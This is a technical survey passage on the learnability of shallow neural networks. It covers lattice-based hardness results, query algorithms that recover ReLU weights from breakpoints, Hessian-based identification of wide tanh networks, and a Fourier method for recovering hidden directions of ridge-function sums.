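Cryptographic hardness results cover every polynomial-time algorithm, but they depend on an unproven assumption. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) starts from a lattice problem called GapSVP. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of d independent vectors. The problem is to decide whether the lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length or longer by at least a given factor. Cryptographers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can do this for any factor polynomial in d.

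The link to learning is a problem called continuous learning with errors. Its samples are pairs (x, z), where x is Gaussian and

z = γ(w·x) + ξ mod 1.

Here w is a hidden random unit vector, ξ is small Gaussian noise, and γ is at least 2√d. The task is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which z is uniformly random and independent of x. Joan Bruna and co-authors proved in 2021 that a polynomial-time algorithm for this task would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP.

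Li and colleagues turn a learner for shallow networks into an algorithm for this task:

1. Apply a triangle wave T to z. The wave has period 1 and slope 1 or −1, so removing whole numbers from z doesn't change T(z), and the small noise ξ changes it only a little.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise. If its standard deviation is at least 100m times that of ξ, where m is the number of samples for the learner, the resulting data are almost indistinguishable from T(γ(w·x)) plus ordinary Gaussian noise. The total variation distance between the two data sets is at most 0.004.
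3. Give these m samples to the learner. Between −R and R, the wave equals a sum of 4R + 2 ReLU neurons with different biases, and for large enough R, Gaussian inputs almost never leave this range.
4. Test the learner's answer on new samples. If z was random, nothing predicts T(z) better than a constant, so a clear improvement over the constant shows that z came from the hidden vector w.

In 100 dimensions, γ = 20 is enough. If R = 120, the network has 482 neurons, and a projection falls outside the range about twice in a billion samples.

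The neurons in this network all have weight vectors along the same line and differ only in their biases and output weights. The function determines its single hidden direction up to sign, but if the lattice conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find that direction from noisy samples. Squaring doesn't help because the square of the wave oscillates just as rapidly as the wave itself, which passes through γ periods within one standard deviation of the projection. Both are therefore almost uncorrelated with any low-degree polynomial.

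The theorem holds for Gaussian noise as small as any chosen inverse polynomial in d, and for learners that beat the constant prediction by only an inverse polynomial. It requires the network's width to grow slightly faster than √(d log d). The noise is essential to the proof. When the noise is exponentially small, a method based on the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász lattice algorithm of 1982 can learn a single neuron with a cosine response. Li and colleagues leave open whether such a fragile method could learn all shallow networks at that noise level, and they doubt its practical value because real data contain more noise.

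### Two hidden layers without noise

Networks with two hidden layers can be hard to learn even from samples without noise. Chen and colleagues start from hard-to-learn functions on strings of zeros and ones, such as parity, which indicates whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. They convert these functions into networks with Gaussian inputs, building on a method that Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi introduced in 2021.

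The sign of a Gaussian coordinate is a random bit, so one can turn a string into a Gaussian vector by giving each coordinate a random size and the sign that its bit dictates. A ReLU network with moderate weights can't compute signs exactly, because its output changes continuously as a coordinate passes through zero. Daniely and Vardi therefore replace the sign by a steep ramp and add a penalty that is large whenever some coordinate lies on the ramp. The lifted function is

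ReLU(f(ramp(z)) − penalty(z)).

The output is zero when the penalty is large, and otherwise the ramp gives the correct bits. Either way, one can compute the output from z and the original label without knowing f, so a learner for the lifted networks would also learn the original functions.

This version adds two hidden layers. Chen and colleagues add only one, for functions such as parity that a network with one hidden layer can compute through a quantity with few possible values. Their network's size is quasi-polynomial in the number of bits, so they use far fewer bits than dimensions. Because parity takes exponentially many statistical queries to learn, the bound is still superpolynomial in d.

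The result for parity covers all statistical-query algorithms and needs no unproven assumption. The trick of reading off the function's number doesn't work here because any two of the hard networks agree on a substantial fraction of inputs. Parity can't be used to prove hardness for all polynomial-time algorithms, since Gaussian elimination learns it from exact labels. To cover all of them, Chen and colleagues use learning with rounding, a problem in which each label is the inner product of the input with a secret vector, computed modulo an integer and then rounded. Rounding hides the secret as noise would, but the labels remain an exact function of the input. A polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers would solve this problem in quasi-polynomial time.

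### What makes the problem easier

This table lists the lower bounds and the assumptions that would let an algorithm avoid them. All inputs are Gaussian, and "efficient" means polynomial-time.

| Bound | Networks | Algorithms ruled out | Ways to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020; Goel and colleagues | One hidden layer, mixed signs, no biases, no noise | Correlational | Positive weights, constant k, well-conditioned directions, chosen inputs, squared outputs |
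| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer, mixed signs, biases, small Gaussian noise | All efficient ones, if GapSVP is hard | Positive weights without biases, constant k, well-conditioned directions, chosen inputs |
| Chen and colleagues, parity | Two hidden layers, no noise | All statistical-query | A fixed number of neurons and no biases |
| Chen and colleagues, rounding | Two hidden layers, no noise | All efficient ones, if learning with rounding is hard | A fixed number of neurons and no biases |

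Positive output weights rule out both constructions. Terms in the even-degree moments can't cancel, and a positive sum of ReLUs is convex, so it can't oscillate like a triangle wave. With constant k, the moments can cancel only up to a fixed degree, and the network has too few creases for a wave with √d periods. Well-conditioned directions also exclude both constructions, because the neuron directions in the hard networks lie in a plane or on a line. If the directions are linearly independent, the second moment can't vanish.

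Choosing the inputs helps because a learner can follow the function along a line and observe its creases directly. For one hidden layer, this leads to polynomial-time algorithms even with mixed signs and biases. But Chen and colleagues prove that networks of some constant depth remain hard to learn even with exact answers to chosen inputs, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds (decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors).

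None of these bounds settles whether shallow ReLU networks with mixed signs, no biases and no noise can be learned to within an error ε in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues still listed this case as open in October 2026. The correlational bounds rule out only some methods, and the triangle wave needs biases, because bias-free neurons along one line can bend only at the origin. A hardness proof would also have to account for squared outputs, which always reveal part of the span of the directions. Hard networks would therefore probably need directions that span many dimensions, so that knowing the span reveals little about individual neurons.

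## What do kinks and curvature reveal when one can choose the inputs?

If the lattice conjecture holds, no efficient learner that sees only noisy random samples can find the triangle-wave network's direction w. But a learner that chooses its inputs can find w almost immediately, because the network is linear between creases, with gradient γw or −γw. The learner can measure the gradient at a point by querying the output there and at a tiny step from that point along each coordinate axis. In 100 dimensions, this takes 101 exact outputs.

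Recovering the hidden directions takes more work when there are many, because the gradient at a point is the sum of the contributions of all the active neurons. The learner can separate these contributions by using the kinks in a ReLU network or the curvature in a smooth one.

### Following a ReLU network along a line

Along a straight line, each neuron's projection changes at a constant rate, so the output is piecewise linear. Its slope changes only at breakpoints, where the line meets a crease. Take the network

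f(x) = s(x₁) + 2s(x₂ − 1),

where s is the ReLU, and follow the line x = (t, 2t).

| Part of the line | Output | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|
| t < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 < t < 1/2 | t | (1, 0) |
| t > 1/2 | 5t − 2 | (1, 2) |

The gradient jumps by (1, 0) at the first breakpoint and by (0, 2) at the second. Only one neuron switches on at each breakpoint, so each jump is a multiple of that neuron's weight vector. If we give the weight vectors length 1, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to sign, and the output weights have sizes 1 and 2. Both output weights are positive because the slope rises at both breakpoints. The second breakpoint is the input (1/2, 1), and the crease there is perpendicular to (0, 1), so it is the line x₂ = 1. This gives a bias of −1 for the direction (0, 1).

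The jumps do not determine the sign of a neuron's direction, because the reversed neuron 2s(1 − x₂) has the same crease and jump.

To find the signs, the learner needs the gradient itself. At (−1, 0) the gradient of f is zero. A reversed first neuron would contribute (−1, 0) there, and a reversed second neuron would contribute (0, −2). These contributions can't cancel, so neither neuron is reversed. One gradient is enough whenever the weight vectors are linearly independent. With more neurons than dimensions, the learner may have to search through many combinations of signs, and several may fit exactly. If the learner only has to predict, it can choose either sign for each neuron and add a linear function and a constant to correct for any wrong signs.

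The learner also has to find the breakpoints. An obvious method is binary search, which compares the gradients at the ends of an interval with the gradient at its midpoint and continues in a half whose endpoints have different gradients. Each step halves the interval, so 30 steps locate a breakpoint to within a billionth of the original length. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) describes earlier work that used this approach. Smitha Milli and co-authors proved in 2019 that the approach recovers a network exactly if the weight vectors are linearly independent and separated in angle. Amit Daniely and Elad Granot obtained a similar result under milder conditions in 2021, and another for networks with two hidden layers. Security researchers have used related heuristics to copy trained networks through queries alone.

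### When breakpoints crowd together

Binary search fails on a narrow bump, such as this function of one variable:

F(x) = s(x − c) − 2s(x − c − δ/2) + s(x − c − δ).

Suppose a network's output is a triangular peak of height δ/2 between c and c + δ, and zero everywhere else. The slope is zero at both ends of a long interval containing the peak, and almost certainly at the interval's midpoint too, so these slopes don't show which half contains the peak. The learner can only try inputs spaced about δ apart, which takes about 1,000 queries if δ = 0.001 and the peak could be anywhere in an interval of length 1.

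Such a bump hardly matters for prediction. If it lies near the origin and the input is standard normal, its average square is about δ³/30, or 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But multiplying the output weights by about 170,000 raises the average square to 1 and leaves the bump just as hard to find. Making δ smaller and the weights larger increases the number of queries needed without limit. So no algorithm can have a query bound that depends only on the size of the function, and the bound of Chen and colleagues also depends on the size of the weights.

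Their algorithm assumes no separation between neurons. It replaces binary search with a fine grid:

1. Draw a random line and cut a long segment of it into short intervals of equal length.
2. At the midpoint of each interval, measure the gradient and the constant term of the local linear piece.
3. For every ordered pair of intervals, subtract one set of measurements from the other. The differences give the weight vector and bias of a candidate neuron.
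4. Query the network at random Gaussian inputs, and fit the outputs by least squares with the candidate neurons, a linear function and a constant.

If a neuron's breakpoint is far enough from all the others, the intervals just before and after it lie on neighbouring linear pieces. The difference between these two pieces gives the neuron exactly, up to sign, with the size of its output weight absorbed into the weight vector. The list contains both signs because it includes each pair in both orders.

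The main difficulty is that breakpoints can be closer together than the grid spacing. Chen and colleagues prove that, on a random line, this is unlikely unless the neurons are similar, with nearly parallel weight vectors and nearly matching creases. They also show that a simpler function can replace a cluster of such neurons with little loss of accuracy. This function is either a linear function plus a constant or a pair of neurons that share a crease and face opposite ways, with the total jump in gradient across the cluster as their weight vector. The learner can measure this jump by comparing the gradients on either side of the cluster, without finding the breakpoints inside it. For two nearly parallel neurons with output weight 1, the total jump is the sum of their weight vectors, so the replacement is the single neuron h from the earlier example. For the bump, the total jump is zero and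 the algorithm ignores it.

With high probability, the learned network has average squared error at most ε under Gaussian inputs. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and bounds on the weights and biases. The result allows biases, output weights of both signs and any number of neurons. No known polynomial-time algorithm that learns from random samples allows all of these.

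However, the polynomial is large. Under the grid formula, halving the target root-mean-square error makes the intervals about 23 times shorter. The algorithm also doesn't produce a clean list of hidden directions. A grid of 1,000 intervals gives 999,000 ordered pairs, and many of the resulting candidates mix several neurons because several breakpoints lie between the paired intervals. Chen and colleagues point out that no algorithm can recover all the weight vectors of an arbitrary network from a bounded number of queries.

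The method also needs very accurate outputs, because the learner estimates slopes by dividing small differences between outputs by the step length. With a step of 10⁻⁶, errors of 10⁻⁷ in the outputs can cause an error of 0.2 in a slope. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's owner might defend against the method by adding noise to the outputs, although they do not prove that this would work.

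### What the Hessian contains

A smooth activation such as tanh has no breakpoints, but it bends almost everywhere. The Hessian of f at x, the matrix of its second derivatives, records this bending. For a shallow network it is

∇²f(x) = a₁s″(w₁·x + b₁)w₁w₁ᵀ + … + a_k s″(w_k·x + b_k)w_k w_kᵀ,

where w_i w_iᵀ is the matrix written w_i^{⊗2} above. Moving x changes the coefficients but not the matrices w_i w_iᵀ.

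The degree-2 Hermite moment is the average of these Hessians over Gaussian inputs, and it does not determine the individual directions. A learner with query access can measure the Hessians separately at any number of points.

If the directions are linearly independent, two Hessians are usually enough to recover them, because the learner can combine the Hessians as it combined the matrices A and M in the section on moments.

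That calculation does not work when k exceeds d, but the Hessians still lie in the space spanned by the k matrices w₁w₁ᵀ, …, w_k w_kᵀ. Each of these matrices has rank one, meaning its columns are all multiples of a single vector. Most other matrices in the space have higher rank. The learner can therefore compute the space from enough Hessians and search it for rank-one matrices.

Counting dimensions shows how many neurons this approach can handle. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so a space of dimension k imposes d(d + 1)/2 − k linear conditions on the matrices in it. Rank-one matrices cuuᵀ, with u a unit vector and c a number, have d free parameters. If there are at least as many conditions as parameters, which means

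k ≤ d(d − 1)/2,

then for directions in general position the only rank-one matrices in the space are multiples of the w_i w_iᵀ. The limit is 45 neurons in ten dimensions and 1,225 in fifty. Once k reaches d(d + 1)/2, the space normally contains every symmetric matrix, so it no longer distinguishes the hidden directions from any others.

### Searching for rank-one matrices

Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, turn this idea into an algorithm for recovering all the weights and biases when k is at least d. Their theorem makes several assumptions:

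- The weight vectors have length 1 and random directions, uniformly distributed over the sphere. In high dimensions, such vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another.
- Every output weight is 1.
- The learner knows the activation and the number of neurons. The activation has three bounded derivatives, and its second derivative is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing over the range of possible biases. For tanh, this restricts the biases to between about −0.6 and 0.6. For the sigmoid, the range is about −1.5 to 1.5.
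- The Hessians vary enough from point to point to span the whole k-dimensional space, with a definite margin.

*Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (Fornasier, Klock and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, left open whether random weight vectors guarantee the last condition. The published paper sketches an argument and says it can be made rigorous.

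The learner draws points from a standard Gaussian and estimates the Hessian at each from outputs at nearby inputs. It treats each Hessian as a long vector and finds the k-dimensional space that best fits all of them. For a matrix M, let P(M) be the projection of M onto this space. The learner then looks for unit vectors u that maximise

‖P(uuᵀ)‖²,

where the norm again treats the matrix as a long vector. With a perfect estimate of the space, this quantity is 1 when uuᵀ lies in the space and less than 1 otherwise. Its highest peaks are therefore at the hidden directions and their negatives.

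The search begins at a random u. Each step adds a multiple of P(uuᵀ)u to u and rescales the result to length 1. When u stops changing, the learner keeps it only if the peak is high enough. It repeats the search from new starting points until it has found k different directions. If k is 1,000 and every direction is equally likely, finding them all takes about 7,500 successful searches on average, because later searches often return directions already found.

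The theorem covers k up to a constant times d²/log² d. The learner needs Hessians at somewhat more than k + k² log k/d points, and each Hessian takes about d² queries. The total number of queries is of order dk² log² k.

This bounds the number of queries but not always the running time. Fornasier and colleagues guarantee polynomial running time when k is proportional to d. For larger k, the difficulty is distinguishing the true peaks from lower ones, and they do not prove that the search does this efficiently. They also cite evidence that tensor decomposition, a related problem, is computationally hard when k is between d^1.5 and d².

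### Recovering the signs and biases

The search gives each direction only up to sign. To find the signs and biases, the learner measures second and third derivatives at the origin along the directions it has found.

Suppose the network is a single neuron tanh(w·x + 0.3), and the search has returned u, which is either w or −w. In both cases, the second derivative along u at the origin is tanh″(0.3), or about −0.533. Since tanh″ takes each value only once between −0.6 and 0.6, the bias must be 0.3 if it lies in that range. The third derivative is about −1.364 if u = w and 1.364 if u = −w, so its sign determines which one the search returned.

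With many neurons, every neuron contributes to each of these measurements. The contribution of neuron i to the n-th derivative along a direction u is proportional to (w_i·u)^n. The learner already has estimates of all the directions, and therefore of these factors, so it can separate the contributions by solving a system of k linear equations. It solves one system for n = 2 to estimate the biases and another for n = 3 to find the signs.

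These first estimates of the biases magnify the errors in the directions. The learner therefore refines the biases by gradient descent on the squared error at random Gaussian inputs, keeping the directions fixed. Fornasier and colleagues prove that if the first estimates are close enough, gradient descent converges up to a remaining error that depends on the accuracy of the directions.

### Accuracy and experiments

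The proof permits an error of only about 10⁻¹⁴ in each neuron's derivatives when there are 1,000 neurons in fifty dimensions and every unspecified constant is set to 1. Estimating a second derivative with steps of length h can multiply an error in the outputs by 1/h² or more, or at least 10,000 when h = 0.01. The theorem therefore assumes outputs without noise.

Fornasier and colleagues tested the method on tanh networks with biases between −0.5 and 0.5. They used h = 0.01, which is much too coarse for the accuracy in the theorem. The method still recovered the weights and biases in all ten repetitions at every size they tried, although the directions were less accurate in low dimensions when k was close to the limit.

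The largest network had 1,000 neurons in fifty dimensions, not far below the limit of 1,225. The theorem would cover only about 110 neurons even if its constant were 1, so the method recovers far more neurons than the theorem guarantees, at least when their directions are random. The learner used about 3,900 Hessians. With the usual difference formulas, each Hessian takes about 5,000 queries, for a total of roughly 20 million. Fitting the biases used another 2.5 million outputs. Finding the directions took less than two minutes on one graphics processor, and the whole procedure less than five. Ordinary training of a student network of the same size failed even after 50 minutes.

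These experiments use random directions in fifty dimensions, which are usually far apart, so they don't show how the method performs when directions lie close together, as they may in a trained network. Two nearly parallel directions give nearly identical matrices w_i w_iᵀ.

Fornasier and colleagues say that queries are convenient but not necessary for finding the space of matrices. A learner can estimate different averages of the Hessians by varying how it weights the outputs at random inputs, even if those outputs are noisy. The number of samples needed then depends on the input distribution and may grow with the dimension. The method for finding the signs and initial biases still uses derivatives at the origin.

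### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, the Hessian also contains terms from later layers. Rauchensteiner (2023), in *Finite sample identification of artificial neural networks*, handles networks whose layers become narrower with depth. He replaces a deeper neuron's weight vector with the gradient, with respect to the network's input, of the value passed to its activation function. He proves that one can recover these gradients from Hessians, but his method for turning them into a complete network is partly heuristic and covers at most three layers.

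*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) gives a full guarantee for a special class of deep networks. The activation is t^r, where r is even and at least 4. The networks have no biases, every layer is narrower than the one before, and all weights after the first layer are non-negative. These conditions make f convex in its input. The weight matrices must also be well conditioned, so the first layer can't have more directions than input dimensions.

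The learner begins by sampling points uniformly from the region where f(x) ≤ 1. Convexity makes this practical, because a random walk that moves along straight lines within the region soon spreads out evenly. The learner then averages two matrices over the sampled points, xxᵀ and the outer product of the gradient with itself. Suppose that there are as many first-layer neurons as dimensions, and let W be the matrix whose columns are their weight vectors. Because r is even, f does not change when any one of the projections w_i·x changes sign. Products of two different projections therefore average to zero, and so do products of the derivatives with respect to them. If X and G are the two averages, this gives

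GX = WEW⁻¹

for some diagonal matrix E. The eigenvectors of GX are the hidden directions, provided that the entries of E are different. Tang and colleagues assume a minimum gap between these entries. If there are fewer neurons than dimensions, the learner first finds the span of the directions from gradients.

After recovering the first layer, the learner can choose the inputs to the second. This sometimes requires complex inputs to the network, because an even power of a real number cannot be negative. The learner can compute the output at a complex input from several real queries, since f is a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree. It repeats the procedure layer by layer and uses two Hessians for the last hidden layer. The method excludes squared activations because they would make the directions in that layer unidentifiable.

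For a network with L layers of weights, the number of queries grows at most like d^(L² + cL), where c is an unspecified constant. With fourth-power activations and four hidden layers, f is a polynomial of degree 256, so finding all its coefficients would take about d²⁵⁶ queries. Such a network has L = 5, so the exponent in the new bound is 25 + 5c. This is a large improvement but still far from practical, since the bound for the first layer alone grows like the 13th power of its width. The analysis also assumes exact outputs and exact real arithmetic.

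## Can directions be found when the response functions are unknown?

The breakpoint method requires ReLU neurons, and the Hessian method has to know the activation before it can find signs and biases. In December 2025, Allen Liu proved that queries can recover hidden directions without any such knowledge. Each neuron may have its own unknown response function, and there may be more neurons than dimensions. The function to be learned is

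f(x) = g₁(v₁·x) + … + g_k(v_k·x),

where the v_i are unit vectors and the g_i are the responses. Biases and output weights are part of the responses, and ordinary neurons that share a line count as one term. The triangle-wave network from the section on hardness, whose hundreds of neurons lie along a single line, therefore has k = 1.

### What Liu proves

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Slope:** Every response has slope at most L in absolute value. It may have kinks, and it may grow without limit.
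- **Angle:** The sine of the angle between any two of the directions is at least γ.
- **Accuracy:** Every answer to a query is within ε of f(x). The errors need not be random, so the learner can't rely on averaging them away.

The learner chooses a radius R and a target error η. If ε is smaller than one over some polynomial in d, k, L, R, 1/γ and 1/η, the algorithm returns a sum of ridge functions that differs from f by at most η at every input of length at most R. It succeeds with any chosen probability below 1, and its running time and number of queries are polynomial in the same quantities. This guarantee is stronger than a small prediction error, which only bounds the average error over inputs.

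A corollary shows that, for a chosen tolerance, the algorithm returns a list of unit vectors, each close to some true direction up to sign. The list includes a vector for every direction whose response differs appreciably from a straight line between −R and R. The vectors are well separated, so no two represent the same direction. Zheng's list for positive networks can use one vector for several neighbouring neurons, whereas Liu's uses a separate vector for each neuron. However, Liu's result requires the assumption about angles, which Zheng's does not.

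### One wave, two points

The method is easiest to see with the response cos(3t). Fourier analysis writes a function as a combination of waves e^{iy·x}, one for each frequency vector y. Each wave oscillates along the direction of its y, at a rate set by the length of y. The Fourier mass at y is the squared magnitude of that wave's coefficient.

The function cos(3v·x) is half of e^{i(3v)·x} plus half of e^{−i(3v)·x}, so its Fourier transform is concentrated at the two points 3v and −3v. For v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), these points are (2, 1, 2) and (−2, −1, −2). Dividing either point by its length gives v, up to sign.

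Any other response along v is a combination of faster and slower waves in the same direction, so its Fourier mass lies on the line through the origin and v. A sum of k ridge functions therefore has all its Fourier mass on k such lines. The responses affect only how the mass is spread along each line, so a learner can look for the lines without knowing the responses.

Take as an example the function

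f(x) = cos(3v₁·x) + cos(7v₂·x),

with v₁ = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and v₂ = (2/7, 3/7, 6/7). The average of f² over a large region is 1, and a quarter of it comes from each of the points ±(2, 1, 2) and ±(2, 3, 6).

### From lines to tubes

A ridge function doesn't fade at large distances, so its total mass is infinite. Liu therefore multiplies f by the Gaussian weight exp(−‖x‖²/(2ℓ²)), which is close to 1 when ‖x‖ is much smaller than ℓ and close to 0 when it is much larger.

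The weight blurs the Fourier transform and turns each line into a tube about 1/ℓ wide. At a distance r from the line, the size of the transform is multiplied by exp(−ℓ²r²/2). With ℓ = 100, this factor is 0.61 at a distance of 0.01 and 0.000004 at a distance of 0.05. A larger ℓ makes the tubes thinner but requires the learner to query longer inputs.

All the tubes overlap near the origin, where the lines meet. Two lines at an angle θ are t sin θ apart at frequency t, so the learner can distinguish them only at frequencies well above 1/ℓ.

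### Measuring the mass in a slice

A learner can estimate the transform at one frequency vector by averaging f(x) times the corresponding wave. Searching for the tubes this way is impractical, because in 100 dimensions almost every frequency vector the learner might try lies outside all of them. The learner needs to measure the mass of a large region at once. The useful regions are slices, which approximately fix the first few coordinates of the frequency vector and leave the others free.

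Liu's estimate uses pairs of queries. The learner draws a random Gaussian centre x and a random offset h, then queries the function at x − h/2 and x + h/2. It multiplies the two outputs together, then multiplies the result by cos(c·h) and a correction factor that is close to 1 for short offsets. The average of this product is the Fourier mass near the frequency c, up to a known constant. If the offsets vary only along the first m coordinates, the estimate depends only on the first m coordinates of the frequency, so it gives the total mass of the slice of frequencies near c in those coordinates.

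In the example, let the offsets vary only along the first axis, with h₁ normal and of variance 200. Both waves have first coordinate 2, so for large ℓ the product of the two outputs averages to about cos(2h₁) over the centres. Multiplying by cos(ch₁) and averaging over h₁ gives

½ exp(−100(c − 2)²).

The result is 0.5 at c = 2, 0.18 at c = 2.1 and 0.00006 at c = 2.3. The slice at first coordinate 2 contains half the mass because it contains (2, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 6). If the offsets vary along the first two axes, the slice around (2, 1) contains a quarter of the mass, and the slice around (2, 2) contains almost none.

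The number of pairs needed doesn't depend on the dimension. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, Liu's bound gives about 8.6 million pairs for 99 percent confidence and an error of 1 percent of the largest possible mass, not counting the effect of errors in the outputs. The formula is a simple average over random offsets because the slice is Gaussian. With a sharp-edged box, some offsets would have negative weight, and the sampling error would be harder to control.

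The learner has to choose its inputs for this estimate because two random inputs in 100 dimensions almost never differ only in their first few coordinates.

### Fixing one coordinate at a time

The search adapts a method for functions of bits that goes back to Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin in 1989. That method finds the large Fourier coefficients of a function by measuring the mass of big groups of coefficients and subdividing only the groups with appreciable mass. Liu does the same with slices:

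1. Choose a random set of perpendicular axes.
2. Try every pair of values on a fine grid for the first two coordinates, leaving out a small disc around the origin.
3. For each pair, try every grid value of the third coordinate and measure the mass of the resulting slice. Discard values with too little mass, and keep one representative of those that remain.
4. Do the same for the fourth coordinate, and so on. If no value has enough mass, abandon this starting pair.
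5. When all d coordinates are fixed, rescale the vector to length 1 and add it to the list.
6. At the end, remove near-duplicates from the list.

In the example, the starting pair (2, 1) gives a third coordinate of 2 and returns (2, 1, 2)/3, which is v₁. The pair (2, 3) gives a third coordinate of 6 and returns v₂. The pair (2, 2) does not produce a direction.

Here the first two coordinates distinguish the lines. If (2, 1, −2) also carried mass, the pair (2, 1) would lead to two possible third coordinates, 2 and −2. In higher dimensions, this could multiply the number of candidates at every step. Random axes prevent this branching because different lines then almost always differ in their first two coordinates. Liu proves that, with probability at least 1 − 1/(10k), all the projected lines are far enough apart for the search. Away from the origin, each starting pair is then close to at most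 one line, which determines the remaining coordinates.

This makes the search feasible. With 100 grid values per coordinate and 100 dimensions, a complete grid has 10²⁰⁰ points. The search starts from 10,000 pairs and tries at most 100 values for each of the 98 other coordinates, for a total of about 10⁸ slices.

When the true coordinate lies between two grid values, the slices around both may contain appreciable mass. Keeping both values at every step could produce 2⁹⁸ candidates, so the algorithm keeps only one. But the slice around that value may be slightly off centre and miss some of the mass. If a tenth were lost at each of 98 coordinates, only 0.003 percent would be left. Liu therefore tests each new coordinate with a narrow slice, then widens the slice in that coordinate before moving to the next, so that almost no mass is lost.

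The search doesn't return false directions. Far from all the lines, the mass is so small that no slice passes the threshold.

### Recovering the response functions

Once the learner has a direction u, it can recover the response by measuring the Fourier transform at points tu. For each t on a fine grid, it averages f(x) times the wave with frequency tu over Gaussian inputs. It then adds up the waves, using these averages as coefficients, and divides by the Gaussian weight to get the response curve. If u is −v rather than the true direction v, the curve is the mirror image of the true response, but the ridge function is the same.

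The learner can't use the lowest frequencies, because the tubes overlap there. This does little harm, because the missing waves hardly change between −R and R and so add up to nearly a constant. The constants of the separate responses can't be identified anyway, because only the sum of those constants affects f. Liu sets every response to zero at t = 0.

Errors in the direction matter more at high frequencies. If u is off by 0.001 radians, the point 100u misses the true line by 0.1. With ℓ = 100, the transform there is e⁻⁵⁰ times its value on the line, so the learner would measure almost nothing. With ℓ = 1, the transform is only half a percent smaller. The algorithm therefore uses two values of ℓ, a large one to find the directions very accurately and a much smaller one to measure the responses.

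Like projection pursuit, the algorithm returns a direction and a curve for each term, but it has a guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover the product x₁x₂, because its response functions are squares, whose slopes are unbounded.

### Why a cube escapes the search

The method can fail when the slope of the response is unbounded, as it is for t³. After weighting, this response becomes t³exp(−t²/(2ℓ²)), whose Fourier transform is negligible beyond a few multiples of 1/ℓ. Nearly all of the transform's mass therefore lies where the tubes overlap. Increasing ℓ doesn't help, because the mass moves towards the origin as fast as the tubes get thinner.

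This is a limitation of the search, since sums of cubes often determine their directions. Other queries work better for polynomials. Along any straight line, a polynomial of degree q is a one-variable polynomial of degree at most q, so exact outputs at q + 1 points (four for a sum of cubes) determine it and all its derivatives along that line. Tang and colleagues use this to compute exact gradients and Hessians for their deep polynomial networks.

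A bound on the slope rules out cubes, and Liu proves that it also rules out every other response that could go undetected near the origin, except nearly linear ones. Suppose first that a response g stays between −1 and 1 and changes by at least r between two points in the interval from −R to R. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of its squared slope over the interval is at least r²/(2R).

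In Fourier terms, the integral of the squared slope equals the integral over y of y² times the mass at frequency y. Because g is bounded, its total mass after weighting is at most √π·ℓ, so frequencies below a contribute at most √π·ℓa². If a is a small fraction of r/√(Rℓ), that is too little to account for the integral of the squared slope, so some of the mass must lie above a.

The threshold a shrinks like 1/√ℓ, while the tubes' width shrinks like 1/ℓ, so for large enough ℓ the response has mass well outside the region where the tubes overlap. With R = 1, r = 0.5 and ℓ = 10⁶, Liu's threshold is about 0.00006, or 62 tube widths from the origin. This argument does not apply to a cube, because a cube is unbounded and its total mass grows like ℓ⁷.

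Responses such as ReLU are unbounded but have bounded slopes, so Liu applies the search to the slopes. The learner estimates the derivative of f along a coordinate axis by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. This derivative is also a sum of ridge functions with the same directions, and its responses are multiples of the bounded slopes g_i′. Because ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, the algorithm first averages f over a small neighbourhood of each input, which makes the slope rise steeply but continuously.

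The search now finds every direction along which the slope changes appreciably. It misses only the directions of nearly linear responses and those of linear responses, which aren't identifiable.

The algorithm integrates the recovered slopes to get the response functions. Each recovered function is flat at the origin because the algorithm puts all the slopes at that point into one shared linear term. A ReLU without a bias is therefore recovered as |t|/2, so the sign of the neuron's direction is lost.

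### Does this make features in superposition identifiable?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. Liu presents the theorem as a way to extract such features. Directions can still be identifiable when they overlap, and the theorem adds an efficient way to find them. But its assumptions are hard for a trained network to satisfy.

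The first difficulty is how accurate the outputs must be. Liu states no exponents, but some can be worked out from the proof. To stop the search from branching, ℓ must grow at least as fast as k³⁰, and the errors in the outputs must be smaller than 1/ℓ¹⁰. For ten neurons, the errors must be below 10⁻³⁰⁰, whereas ordinary double-precision arithmetic has relative errors of about 10⁻¹⁶. The exponents are so large mainly because the wide slices in the proof are only slightly wider than the narrow ones. A more careful analysis could probably reduce them greatly, but the current theorem gives no guarantee at the precision of real computers.

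The learner also has to be able to query inputs of any length, and sometimes long inputs are necessary. Suppose a response equals t² for |t| ≤ 10 and continues as a straight line on each side, with slope 20 for t > 10 and −20 for t < −10. Its slope is bounded, so the theorem applies. Now suppose we add two ridge functions with this response along perpendicular directions in the plane. For inputs of length at most 10, the sum is x₁² + x₂² whatever the two directions are, so the learner needs longer inputs to find the directions, even if the outputs are exact.

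Long inputs can also separate networks whose outputs are nearly identical on shorter inputs. The outputs of the two five-neuron tanh networks from the section on identifiability differ by about 0.19 at an input of length 100 along the vector n, which points across the fan of directions.

In a trained network, however, inputs that long may lie far outside the range it normally receives, so directions found there may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Many language models also rescale each hidden vector to a standard length before using it. A function whose output doesn't depend on the length of its input can't be a sum of continuous ridge functions unless it is constant. If the researcher instead queries the part of the network after the rescaling, its normal inputs have a fixed length.

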